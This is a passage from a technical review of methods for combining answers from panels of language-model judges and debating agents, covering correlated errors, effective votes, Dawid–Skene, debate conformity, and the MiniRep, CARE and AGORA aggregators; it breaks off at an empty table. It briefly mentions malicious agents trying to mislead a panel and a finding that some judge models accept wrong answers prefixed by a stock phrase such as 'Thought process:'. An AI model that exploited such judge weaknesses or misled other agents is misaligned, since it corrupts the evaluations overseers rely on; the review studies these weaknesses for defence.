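*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an aggregator designed for cases in which some agents may be trying to mislead the others. It gives each agent a reputation that changes from task to task. An answer scores well if it agrees with the other answers and a small language model judges it to be correct. To address the problem of near-copies, the method also limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model.

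The experiments tested MiniRep with ten agents on 100 tasks from each of three data sets. When all the agents were honest, its average accuracy on competition mathematics was 66.75%, against 59.25% for majority voting, the best of seven other methods. When three agents were malicious, it scored 61.95%, against 54.37% for the best alternative. The other results were mixed. With honest agents, majority voting scored higher on programming (79.50% against 77.75%) and on one of two measures for recognising emotions in text.

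The agents answered only once and never saw one another's answers, so the experiment does not show how MiniRep would perform after a debate. It also compares whole systems, so the gain in mathematics may come mainly from the small model that checks each answer rather than from the reputations. The seven alternatives did not include Dawid–Skene or MACE, although both would have been natural choices. With only 100 tasks per data set, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points. The researchers present their results as descriptive and report no significance tests.

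## How often language models make the same mistakes

Dawid–Skene takes agreement between agents as evidence that they are right. This works only if agents seldom make the same mistake.

### When two of three agents are copies

Suppose three agents answer questions with two options, each correct equally often. Two agents are copies of one model and always give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time. The third agent errs independently and is right 80% of the time, so the best rule is to follow it.

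The two copies win every majority vote, so EM initially takes their answers as correct, and the first M-step estimates each copy's accuracy as 1.00. The third agent agrees with the copies when all three are right, on 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of items, and when all three are wrong, on 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%, so its estimated accuracy is 0.56. The next E-step gives the copies' answers a posterior probability of 1, and the estimates stay the same in later cycles. EM therefore returns the copies' answer on every item and is right 60% of the time.

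A better starting point or more items would not prevent this, and a test of fit would not detect it, because these estimates exactly reproduce the frequency of every pattern of responses. With 1,000 items, smoothing would lower the copies' estimated accuracy only to about 0.999.

Much less copying can also lower accuracy. Suppose the two weak agents answer independently, except that one repeats the other's answer on a random 3% of items. They then agree on 53.4% of items instead of 52%. With unlimited data, the estimated weights would let the pair outvote the third agent, and accuracy would fall from 80% to 74%. With copying on about 8% of items, every pair of agents would agree equally often, so the method would give all three the same estimated accuracy. This case is unusually sensitive because agents that are right 60% of the time agree only slightly more often than coin tosses do, so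 a small amount of copying greatly raises their estimated accuracy.

### The effective number of votes

Kohli compared the labels of nine language-model judges with reference answers to measure how often the judges make the same mistakes. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They labelled 1,000 items from each of four data sets. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided how two sentences are related. In AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explains some observations, and in RewardBench, which of two responses to a prompt is better. For the first three data sets, the reference answer is the one that most of 100 human annotators chose.

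Kohli recorded each judge's errors as a list of ones and zeros and calculated the correlation between the lists for all 36 pairs of judges. On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391. At that correlation, two judges that are each wrong on 32% of items would both be wrong on 19% of items, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

The effective number of votes turns this correlation into a panel size. If k agents err independently and the variance of one agent's errors is v, the variance of their average is v/k. If every pair has correlation r, the variance is larger, at (v/k)(1 + (k − 1)r). The panel therefore averages out errors only as well as n independent agents would, where

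n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For Kohli's panel, n is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. As k grows, n approaches 1/r, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would provide only about 2.6 independent votes. Five of the nine judges already provide 1.96 on average.

Kohli also simulated a panel with the same error rates as the real judges but independent errors. The simulation sorted the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, estimated each judge's error matrix within each group, and drew each judge's response separately from the matching row, 10,000 times per item. On MNLI, the majority vote was right 94% of the time for the simulated panel and 72.0% for the real one. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the real judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared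 with the almost 100% expected under independence.

The simulated judges also did worse on the more ambiguous items, so the difficulty that judges share on such items cannot explain most of the gap. Kohli attributes 6.8% of the gap to difficulty when the items are divided into three groups, and 13.5% when they are divided into ten. Difficulty could explain more than this, because some items may be hard for language models for reasons that do not make human annotators disagree.

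### Dawid–Skene on the same panel

| Data set | Effective votes | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Across the four data sets, Dawid–Skene got six fewer of the 4,000 items right than a plain vote did. It got 13 fewer right on MNLI, one fewer on SNLI, eight more on AlphaNLI and the same number on RewardBench.

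Kohli concludes that the correlated judges are the problem, not the aggregation method, citing a vote weighted by each judge's known accuracy that reached only 72.2% on MNLI. This test is weak because the judges' accuracies on MNLI, which ranged from 64% to 72%, were too similar for the weights to matter much. Any five judges outweighed the other four, so the weights could change the result only on the 11 items where the vote was tied. Log-odds weights would have had the same limitation. On SNLI, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points, so better weights existed, although Kohli needed the reference answers to identify that judge.

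Conditional independence has to be tested within each class, because two agents that both do badly on one class will make correlated errors over the whole data set even if their errors are independent within each class. Kohli also calculated the correlation separately for each true answer on MNLI, and the assumption failed in every class. The correlation was 0.47 for pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first and 0.48 for contradictions. For the remaining pairs, the panel had 2.40 effective votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.34.

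### Ambiguous items and other limits

The majority answer among annotators is not always reliable, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the most ambiguous third, and on 22 of them fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the reference answer. Some of these shared mistakes may be reasonable readings of unclear sentences.

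Ambiguity is probably not the main cause. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. It had even fewer on RewardBench, where every item has a fixed answer. Human annotators also seem to share fewer mistakes than the models do. Random samples of ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the responses barely changed the results. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the effective number of votes to 1.94 and accuracy to 69.2%, which is worrying for debates because agents normally write out their reasoning. But Kohli's judges never read one another's responses, so their correlation comes from what the models and items have in common before any debate begins. In all four tasks, the judges also chose among two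 or three labels, and models may err more independently when they write longer answers.

### Evidence from larger groups of models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on HuggingFace's public leaderboard. If models picked wrong options at random, as the one-coin model assumes, two wrong models would match 33% of the time on HELM and 12.7% on HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options. The actual averages were 60% and 42%.

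Kim and colleagues' measure and Kohli's cover different parts of the problem. Models can err on the same items and choose different wrong answers, or err on the same items no more often than chance but choose the same answers when they do. To compare the two effects, suppose three agents are each right on 70% of questions with four equally common options. The formula that derives one-coin accuracies from agreement rates then gives:

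| What the agents' mistakes have in common | Rate of agreement | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 70% |
| The same wrong option in 60% of joint errors | 54% | 72% |
| The same items, with r = 0.391 | 63% | 78% |
| Both | 68% | 81% |

Errors on the same items inflate the estimates more than agreement on the same wrong option does. The two figures come from different data sets, so the last row is only illustrative, but an overestimate of 11 points is close to the smallest in WISE's error matrices. The selected answers become less accurate mainly when some agents share more mistakes than others.

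Kim and colleagues found that models agree more often on wrong answers when they come from the same company, have the same architecture or are more accurate. According to their regression for HELM, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same answer to about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. Near-copies can be hard to recognise. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them. A panel that included both would have much the same problem as the one with two copies.

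Some of the apparent errors could be mistakes in the answer key, in which case the models that agree are right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it tested got wrong. On some of these, every model chose the same option, as you would expect if the key were wrong. On others, the models' choices were almost as scattered as random ones, so a wrong key is a less likely explanation.

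In a later study, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between all pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The count is small, but the 95% confidence interval for the observed rate, 3.0% to 8.1%, is entirely above the prediction. No voting rule can answer these problems correctly, because no model gave the right answer.

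Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a whole group fails, which limits what the effective number of votes can show. Suppose three agents each err half the time and no pair's errors are correlated, so the formula gives three effective votes. At least two different sets of four equally common error patterns fit this description. If one pattern has nobody wrong and the other three each have a different pair of agents wrong, a majority vote is right 25% of the time. If one pattern has everybody wrong and the other three each have a different single agent wrong, the vote is right 75% of the time.

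### Whether different model families help

Choosing agents from different developers seems to reduce shared mistakes only a little. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation on MNLI was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges with 1.93 effective votes in total, fewer than the full panel had.

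Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may achieve little. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept a share p of false claims, and their errors on those claims have correlation r, then both accept a share p² + rp(1 − p). The first term does not depend on r. When p is 20%, reducing r from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true-or-false claims, mainly using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both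 accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

These results weaken the case for choosing reviewers by model family. They do not refute Lu and colleagues' finding that reviewers from other families were the most useful, because Lu and colleagues had models check written solutions, while Gorbett and colleagues had two models separately judge the same short claims.

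Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They give each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. If this happens for six of 100 pairs, both models accept at least six of the 100 false claims. After a correction for a general tendency to answer yes, the method detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text responses. It misses errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because each model's answers are then consistent.

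### How debate adds dependence

Agents in a debate can become dependent without reading one another's answers. For example, WISE's solvers all get comments from the same reviewers. Suppose three independent solvers are each right on 60% of questions with two options. All three then read a comment that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and each solver adopts its suggestion with probability one half. The comment raises each solver's accuracy to 65% and the accuracy of a majority vote from 65% to 69%. But any two solvers now agree on 65% of questions, and a one-coin model fitted to the new answers would estimate each solver's accuracy at 77%. When all three solvers give the same answer, it is right 77% of the time, but the fitted model would give it a 98% probability of being right.

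When agents do read one another's answers, the effect can be much stronger. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran debates between three copies of a model and compared them with a control in which the same agents reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing any messages. The control separates the effect of communication from that of extra thinking. The table shows the results after three rounds:

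| Model | Effective votes, debate | Effective votes, no messages | Increase in unanimous wrong answers due to messages | Debate's gain in accuracy over a vote on first answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.07 | 1.31 | 3.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.07 | 1.62 | 7.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.07 | 1.27 | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |

The copies were far from independent even without messages. Debate removed most of the remaining independence and raised accuracy slightly, though the gain was not statistically significant for Llama. In longer debates on 600 questions, the three Qwen agents agreed 99.3% of the time by the twelfth round and were unanimously wrong on 13.7% of questions.

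The later rounds mostly spread the opinion that most agents already held. When the first answers split two to one and the group later became unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. Batra and colleagues also interrupted agents that had just read the others' messages and made them answer before they could write any reasoning. Among the Qwen agents that changed their answers during debate, 65% already gave their new answer at that point, compared with 22% of those that changed their answers without messages. The reasoning such an agent then writes is therefore a weak independent check on its answer. However, in the Qwen experiments, the reasoning in a message had about twice as much influence as the answer it stated, so the agents were not simply counting votes.

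Estornell and Liu offer a theoretical explanation in *Multi-LLM Debate*. In their model, an agent first infers what the question is about, then answers accordingly. Each response it reads multiplies the weight of the interpretations that would make that response likely. Ten similar responses therefore count as ten separate pieces of evidence, even if they all come from the same misconception. Dawid–Skene overcounts copied agents in the same way. Estornell and Liu also showed real models 11 earlier responses and varied how many gave a particular answer. The models were more likely to repeat the answer when more of the responses gave it. Showing them a smaller, more varied set of responses reduced this effect.

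*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measured conformity in teams of ten copies of the same model. On difficult science and logic questions, Qwen2.5-7B agents gave the most common answer from the previous round 85.5% of the time. The most common answer is often correct, so this figure alone does not prove conformity, and a comparison with agents that revised their answers alone is more informative. Debate raised the average share of agents giving the most common answer from 81.7% to 90.1%, but team accuracy was 60.7% with debate and 66.7% without messages. On a set of arithmetic problems, limiting each agent to two other agents' responses lowered the rate of following the majority only from 73.4% to 69.4%.

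Debate can reduce agreement. On the arithmetic problems, Ministral-3-8B agents that saw other agents' work abandoned correct answers 70% of the time, and the average share of agents giving the most common answer fell from 55.2% to 42.3%. The messages seem to have disrupted this model's reasoning.

Most of these experiments used copies of small models. Mixed teams might resist conformity better, although Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that accuracy could fall during debates between models of different ability, even when the stronger models were in the majority. Agents often gave up correct answers to agree with the others.

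### Fitting the model to first answers only

If debate creates so much dependence, it might be better to estimate the agents' reliabilities from their first answers, before they read anything, because later answers are not independent evidence. If an agent that is right 70% of the time on two-option questions repeats its answer in three rounds, the answer still has a 70% chance of being right. A program that treated the three answers as independent would put the chance at 93%.

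Choi and colleagues prove a related result, that in a simplified model, debate between identical agents changes individual beliefs but adds no information on average. An agent's belief in the right answer is that answer's share of the agent's imaginary votes, and each response the agent reads adds one vote for the answer it gives. If every agent starts with a belief of p, a fraction p of the new votes will be for the right answer on average, so the expected belief stays at p. The model leaves out the possibility that a correct argument is more persuasive than a wrong one. If it is, later rounds can improve accuracy, but the answers in those rounds still would not be independent.

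When the agents are copies of one model, ignoring the later rounds of debate seems to lose little accuracy. Batra and colleagues found a loss of about one percentage point or less. In Choi and colleagues' tests of Llama-3.1-8B, voting on the first answers averaged 72.4% accuracy, compared with 69.9% for the best debate format. However, Batra and colleagues also found that agents were most likely to fail to state a readable answer in the first round, and counting those failures as wrong made debate look about three percentage points better than voting. Dawid–Skene can treat them as missing answers instead.

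Models' first answers may also contain disagreements that a debate would remove. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of different models look for errors in GPT-4's responses. Always choosing the correct model when the two disagreed would have led to 18% to 77% fewer mistakes than using the better model alone. For two models that err independently, each on 20% of yes-or-no questions, the reduction would be 80%. When the models debated until they agreed, their performance was close to the average of the two. Much of the potential gain was therefore present before the debate, although one cannot tell from the two models' answers alone which model to trust.

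Fitting only first answers would not restore independence, since Kohli's judges gave only first answers and these were still dependent. It would also ignore real improvements from useful feedback. One compromise is to estimate the agents' accuracies from their first answers and use them to weight a vote on their final answers. In the example with the shared comment, the original accuracies of 60% would give a unanimous final answer a probability of 77%, which is correct only because the higher accuracy of the final answers happens to cancel out their dependence. In a debate where agents copied more, the same weights would still make the result too certain. None of these experiments compared Dawid–Skene fitted to first answers with the same model fitted to later ones.

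A modest number of labelled items would show how seriously shared mistakes affect a particular panel. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes stabilised after 200 to 300 items. Measuring the effective number of votes on both first and final answers would separate the dependence between agents that existed before the debate from the dependence that the debate added.

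## Aggregators that relax the assumptions

In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed several alternatives to Dawid–Skene for panels of language models. Some let the judges' errors depend on one another. Others use the order of the points on a rating scale, or estimate the judges' weights from how well their answers predict one another.

### Couplings between judges

Balasubramanian and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose atoms influence one another. Each judge votes yes (yⱼ = 1) or no (yⱼ = 0) on an item whose true answer z is also yes or no. The model gives the probability of a set of votes as

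ln P(votes | z) = Σⱼ hⱼ(z) yⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖ(z) yⱼyₖ − c(z)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of judges. The field hⱼ(z) sets how readily judge j votes yes when the true answer is z. The coupling Wⱼₖ(z) is positive if judges j and k tend to vote yes together, and negative if a yes from one makes a yes from the other less likely. The constant c(z) makes the probabilities add up to one. If all the couplings are zero, this is the Dawid–Skene model for two options.

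To compare yes with no, we subtract the formula for z = no from the formula for z = yes and add the log-odds of the class priors:

ln(odds of yes) = b + Σⱼ [hⱼ(yes) − hⱼ(no)] yⱼ + Σ [Wⱼₖ(yes) − Wⱼₖ(no)] yⱼyₖ

The constant b contains all the terms that do not depend on the votes. The products yⱼyₖ make the best rule quadratic in the votes. If the couplings are the same whichever answer is true, the second sum is zero and the best rule is an ordinary weighted vote.

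Even then, the weights differ from those of Dawid–Skene. Suppose that yes and no are equally common, judges A and B are each right 70% of the time, and judge C is right 80% of the time. Whatever the true answer, A and B are both right on 60% of items, both wrong on 20% and split on the rest, and C's errors are independent of theirs. If A and B vote yes and C votes no, the pair's agreement multiplies the odds of yes by 60/20 = 3 and C's vote divides them by 4, so no is the better answer, with a probability of 57%. A rule that assumes independence would instead multiply the odds by (0.7/0.3)² = 5.4 for A and B's votes, which makes yes the more probable answer. Without an answer key the mistake would be larger, because the accuracies estimated from agreement rates would be 89% for A and B and only 65% for C.

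Now suppose A and B share mistakes only when the true answer is yes. When it is no, they err independently, and each is still right 70% of the time.

| Votes of A and B | Probability if the answer is yes | Probability if the answer is no | Effect on the odds of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 0.60 | 0.09 | × 6.7 |
| Split | 0.20 | 0.42 | × 0.48 |
| Both no | 0.20 | 0.49 | × 0.41 |

One "yes" vote hardly changes the odds, but a second raises them fourteenfold. Fixed weights cannot reproduce this, because they give each judge's "yes" the same effect whatever the other judge votes. A split vote is also evidence for "no" here, while Dawid–Skene would treat the two votes as cancelling out.

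The couplings add many parameters. The table compares their number with the number of free frequencies in the votes:

| Judges | Free frequencies | No couplings | Same couplings for yes and no | Separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 21 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 28 | 43 |

Three judges' votes therefore cannot determine the couplings without an answer key or strong prior beliefs, and separate couplings require at least five judges.

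Balasubramanian and colleagues estimate the parameters by EM. The constant c(z) is slow to compute for a large panel because it sums over every possible pattern of votes, so they use a pseudo-likelihood, which replaces the probability of the whole pattern with the probability of each judge's vote given the others' votes. The M-step then becomes a set of regressions, one for each judge and true answer, weighting each item by its posterior probability of having that answer.

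### A fixed error rate with any number of judges

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a rule based on independence can keep a fixed error rate however many judges vote, while the error rate of the best rule falls to zero. In their most extreme example, every judge votes yes half the time whatever the true answer. If the true answer is no, the votes split about evenly. If it is yes, most of the judges agree with one another, but they are as likely to agree on no as on yes. Each vote on its own gives no information about the true answer, so a rule that treats judges separately always gives whichever answer is more often true. The size of the majority does give information, and the error rate of a rule that uses it approaches zero as judges are added.

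A second theorem covers judges that are individually better than chance. As an example that meets its conditions, suppose a very large panel classifies comments as toxic or harmless, and half are toxic. About 30% of the judges call a harmless comment toxic. For four-fifths of the toxic comments, 93% of the judges vote toxic. For the remaining fifth, only 7% do, because the judges share a blind spot. Each judge is then right on 70% of harmless comments and 76% of toxic ones. The independence-based rule treats a 7% toxic vote as overwhelming evidence that a comment is harmless, so it is wrong on a tenth of all comments. The best rule classifies these comments as toxic, because harmless comments never get so few toxic votes.

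This example also shows that the conditions are unusual, because the best rule must overturn a nearly unanimous vote. That makes sense only if judges are nearly unanimous more often when they are wrong than when they are right. Real panels usually agree on easy items, and when Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. If some harmless comments were so obviously harmless that only 7% of the judges objected, the vote could no longer separate them from the missed toxic ones. The theorems also assume that the rules use the true parameters, and Balasubramanian and colleagues say they have yet to extend the theory to parameters estimated by EM.

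They also construct an example with three judges in which judges 1 and 3 tend to vote alike. When judge 1 votes no and the other two vote yes, the coupled model gives yes a 4% probability and the independence-based rule gives it 97%, even though both use the correct error rates for each judge. However, this pattern occurs on only about one item in 400. Over all eight possible patterns, their numbers imply an accuracy of 86.2% for the best rule and 83.8% for the independence-based one.

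### Tests on relevance, toxicity and summaries

The experiments used six judges: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b, two Llama 4 models and DeepSeek-R1. In the relevance task, they decided whether a passage contained the answer to a question. In the toxicity task, they judged 4,000 online comments, sampled so that clear and disputed cases were equally common. In the summarisation task, they decided whether summaries of 1,100 news articles were correct. A program had written the incorrect summaries to resemble the correct ones. The aggregators learned their parameters from 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items, and the table gives their average accuracy on the remaining items over 20 random splits.

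| Task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Same couplings for yes and no | Separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summarisation | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

Separate couplings improved on Dawid–Skene by seven or eight points, far more than the difference between most aggregators on human labels. On relevance and toxicity, the model with shared couplings, which is still a weighted vote, achieved more than half of this gain.

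The main comparison leaves out the best single judge, so it is unclear whether the panel did better than that judge alone, especially on summaries, where half of the items were correct and the best rule scored only 68%. Balasubramanian and colleagues also tuned the models' settings by hand for the best performance. If they measured performance on labelled items, the coupled models had help that a user without an answer key would lack. These models have more settings to tune than Dawid–Skene does, so tuning may account for part of their gain.

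### Shared biases as hidden causes

Couplings describe which judges agree, but not why. One possible cause is a bias shared by many judges, such as a preference for long answers. Balasubramanian and colleagues show that a weak hidden bias of this kind produces nearly the same votes as a set of couplings in which the coupling between two judges is the product of the bias's effects on each.

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) model such causes directly. They assume that the judges' scores depend on the true quality of an answer and on one or more confounders, which are hidden properties that sway several judges but are not part of that quality. Their method starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, which shows how strongly two judges' scores are related when the other judges' scores are held fixed. It splits this matrix into a part with few non-zero entries,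 for direct links between particular judges, and a part with a simple repeated structure, for the hidden causes.

One version, CARE-SVD, takes the strongest hidden cause as the true quality. The other, CARE-Tensor, sorts the judges into three groups that should be independent once both the quality and the confounder are fixed. It then separates the combinations of quality and confounder much as the spectral start for EM separates the true answers. Both versions need information from outside the votes to identify which cause is quality. If nearly all the judges' votes depend more on length than on correctness, the strongest shared cause is length, and the method would score answers by length. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human ratings when this seems likely.

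They tested the method with 11 to 20 small models as judges. On six sets of yes-or-no judgements and preferences, CARE-Tensor averaged 72.2%, MACE 67.3%, CARE-SVD 66.3%, a majority vote 63.9% and Dawid–Skene 61.6%. CARE-Tensor beat Dawid–Skene on all six sets, but by less than two points on two of them. CARE-SVD was the best method on two sets and the worst on another, so a user would have to know which version to choose without labels to compare them.

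Much of Dawid–Skene's deficit came from two sets about the quality and safety of chatbot responses, on which it scored 55% while majority voting scored 70%. Lack of independence alone probably does not explain this, because MACE also assumes independence and scored 73% on both sets. With two options, the main differences between the models are that MACE fixes equal class priors and its parameters do not allow a judge to be worse than chance. EM may therefore have found a solution for Dawid–Skene in which the two hidden classes did not correspond to the right and wrong answers.

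CARE tests whether aggregation can correct a flaw that many judges share. Some models accept a wrong answer if it consists of a stock phrase such as "Thought process:". With that phrase, a majority vote accepted 67% of the wrong answers and CARE-Tensor accepted none. For most other phrases and symbols the improvement was smaller, and CARE-Tensor still accepted between 37% and 50% of the answers.

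### Ordered ratings and few items

Dawid–Skene treats the points on a rating scale as unrelated categories. If a judge often gives a 4 to work that deserves a 5, the model does not use this to estimate how often the judge gives a 3 to work that deserves a 4. On a five-point scale, it therefore estimates 20 separate probabilities for each judge, which is a lot when only a few hundred items are available.

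*AGORA* (December 2026) replaces the error matrix with a graded-response model, which psychologists use for questionnaires and exams. Each item has a hidden quality θ, which is a number rather than a category and follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. The probability that judge j gives a rating of at least k is

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αⱼθ − βⱼₖ)))

The discrimination αⱼ measures how sharply the judge's ratings rise with quality, and is close to zero for a judge that rates at random. The thresholds βⱼₖ describe how the judge uses the scale. A scale with K points has K − 1 thresholds, so each judge has K parameters instead of K(K − 1). As with MACE, the two counts are equal when K is 2.

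For example, suppose a judge gives marks of 0, 1 or 2 and has a discrimination of 2 and thresholds of −1 and 1. An item of average quality gets a 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 27%, 46% and 27%, respectively. An item one standard deviation better gets a 2 with probability 73%. If both thresholds were two units lower, the average item would get a 2 with probability 73%, so a 2 from this more lenient judge would be weaker evidence of quality.

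EM alternates between estimating the quality of each item and re-estimating the discriminations and thresholds. If the judges rate several aspects of each item, such as the coherence and relevance of a summary, the method also estimates how these aspects are correlated, so ratings of one help to estimate the others.

*AGORA* proves that, for scales of three to ten points, Dawid–Skene nearly always needs more items than AGORA to reach the same accuracy, measured by the squared correlation between estimated and true quality. This holds even when the assumptions of both models are true. In a worked case with five judges and a three-point scale, the loss from estimating the parameters is about 2.35/N for AGORA and 8.37/N for Dawid–Skene, where N is the number of items. Dawid–Skene therefore needs about 3.6 times as many items, and on a five-point scale about 12 times as many. The difference matters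 mainly when N is small. On the three-point scale, the formulas give losses of about 0.05 and 0.17 at 50 items, but only 0.001 and 0.003 at 2,500.

The tests confirm this pattern. They used 100 random panels of five judges, drawn from ten models that included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judges rated news summaries (SummEval), chatbot replies (Topical-Chat) and translations from English into German (WMT22). The figures are rank correlations with human ratings:

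| Data set | Items | Mean rating | Dawid–Skene | MACE | CARE | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 50 | 0.518 | 0.514 | 0.528 | 0.518 | 0.545 |
| SummEval | 1,600 | 0.543 | 0.561 | 0.540 | 0.559 | 0.568 |
| Topical-Chat | 50 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.718 | 0.701 | 0.728 |
| Topical-Chat | 360 | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.712 | 0.709 | 0.729 |
| WMT22 | 50 | 0.441 | 0.420 | 0.443 | 0.436 | 0.450 |
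| WMT22 | 19,725 | 0.434 | 0.438 | 0.434 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

With 50 items, AGORA's lead over Dawid–Skene was about 0.03 on every data set, and Dawid–Skene did worse than averaging the ratings. With all the items, Dawid–Skene did better than averaging, and AGORA's lead shrank to between 0.001 and 0.012. CARE did no better than Dawid–Skene on the full data sets. It may need more than five judges to separate quality from confounders.

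Judges that rated at random also had little effect on AGORA. In a separate 50-item test on summaries, adding eight such judges lowered the correlation from 0.550 to 0.548 for AGORA, from 0.522 to 0.438 for Dawid–Skene, and from 0.523 to 0.410 for the mean. However, AGORA still assumes that judges err independently given the item's quality. According to the paper, its result inherits any bias that all the judges share.

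The reviewers in a WISE debate also use a three-point scale, with 0 for wrong, 1 for cannot tell and 2 for correct. A graded-response model would need three parameters per reviewer, compared with six in WISE, and its thresholds could capture how much more readily some reviewers give a 2 than others. But the answer to a multiple-choice question is either right or wrong, so a continuous quality makes little sense. If the hidden quality can take only two values, each reviewer has three parameters, compared with four for separate tables of marks for right and wrong answers, which is a small reduction when each reviewer marks thousands of answers.

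The graded-response model would also have to treat 1 as a point between wrong and correct. A reviewer that gives a 1 because it cannot read a picture is reporting a lack of information, which may be unrelated to the answer's quality. The method is probably better suited to debates about essays, proofs or computer programs, where an answer can be partly right and there may be only a few dozen items.

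### Weights from predicted agreement

Ai and colleagues propose two rules that need different information. Optimal Weight, the weighted vote they proved to be the best possible under independence, requires each agent's accuracy. Inverse Surprising Popularity requires only the rates at which one agent gives each answer when another gives a particular answer, which an analyst can calculate without knowing any true answers.

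The second rule, from Ai and colleagues, adapts surprising popularity, an older method for human crowds. Surprising popularity predicts how many votes each option should get from how people's answers are usually correlated, and picks the option that most exceeds its prediction. It works when a well-informed minority knows that most people will be wrong. Ai and colleagues' rule instead predicts, for each agent, how the others would vote if that agent had given a different answer, and picks the option whose actual votes most exceed this counterfactual prediction.

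The rule is simpler than it sounds. After a program shuffles the options, everything depends on the rate g at which two agents agree. If agent j chose an option, the counterfactual probability that another agent also chooses it is (1 − g)/(K − 1). If agent j did not choose it, the probability is higher by (Kg − 1)/(K − 1)². Inverse Surprising Popularity is therefore a weighted vote in which agent j has the weight

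1 + the average of (Kg − 1)/(K − 1)² over the other agents

With two options, this is twice the agent's average rate of agreement with the others.

These weights are always close to equal. For agents that are no worse than chance, they lie between 1 and 1 + 1/(K − 1), so one agent cannot outvote two others that agree. In the five-option example with accuracies of 90%, 40% and 40%, the weights are 1.05, 1.04 and 1.04. The two weak agents still win when they agree, although the strong agent is more likely to be right. With three or four agents, the rule can differ from a majority vote only when the vote is tied. Ai and colleagues prove that the rule gives the true answer a larger average lead over its expected vote than majority voting does, but this does not prove that the rule is right more often.

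They also describe two ways to use Optimal Weight without an answer key. The first finds the accuracies that best reproduce the observed rates of agreement. The second provisionally treats the answers from Inverse Surprising Popularity as correct, measures how often each agent matches them, and votes again with the resulting weights. The second method is much like one cycle of EM for the one-coin model, starting from slightly better answers than a majority vote gives.

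In the main test, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 answered questions from three data sets. In UltraFeedback they chose the better of two responses, in MMLU they answered four-option exam questions, and in ARMMAN they predicted which women would drop out of a health information programme in India. The two versions of Optimal Weight had identical scores:

| Data set | Majority vote | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Optimal Weight, no answer key | Best single model |
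|---|---|---|---|---|
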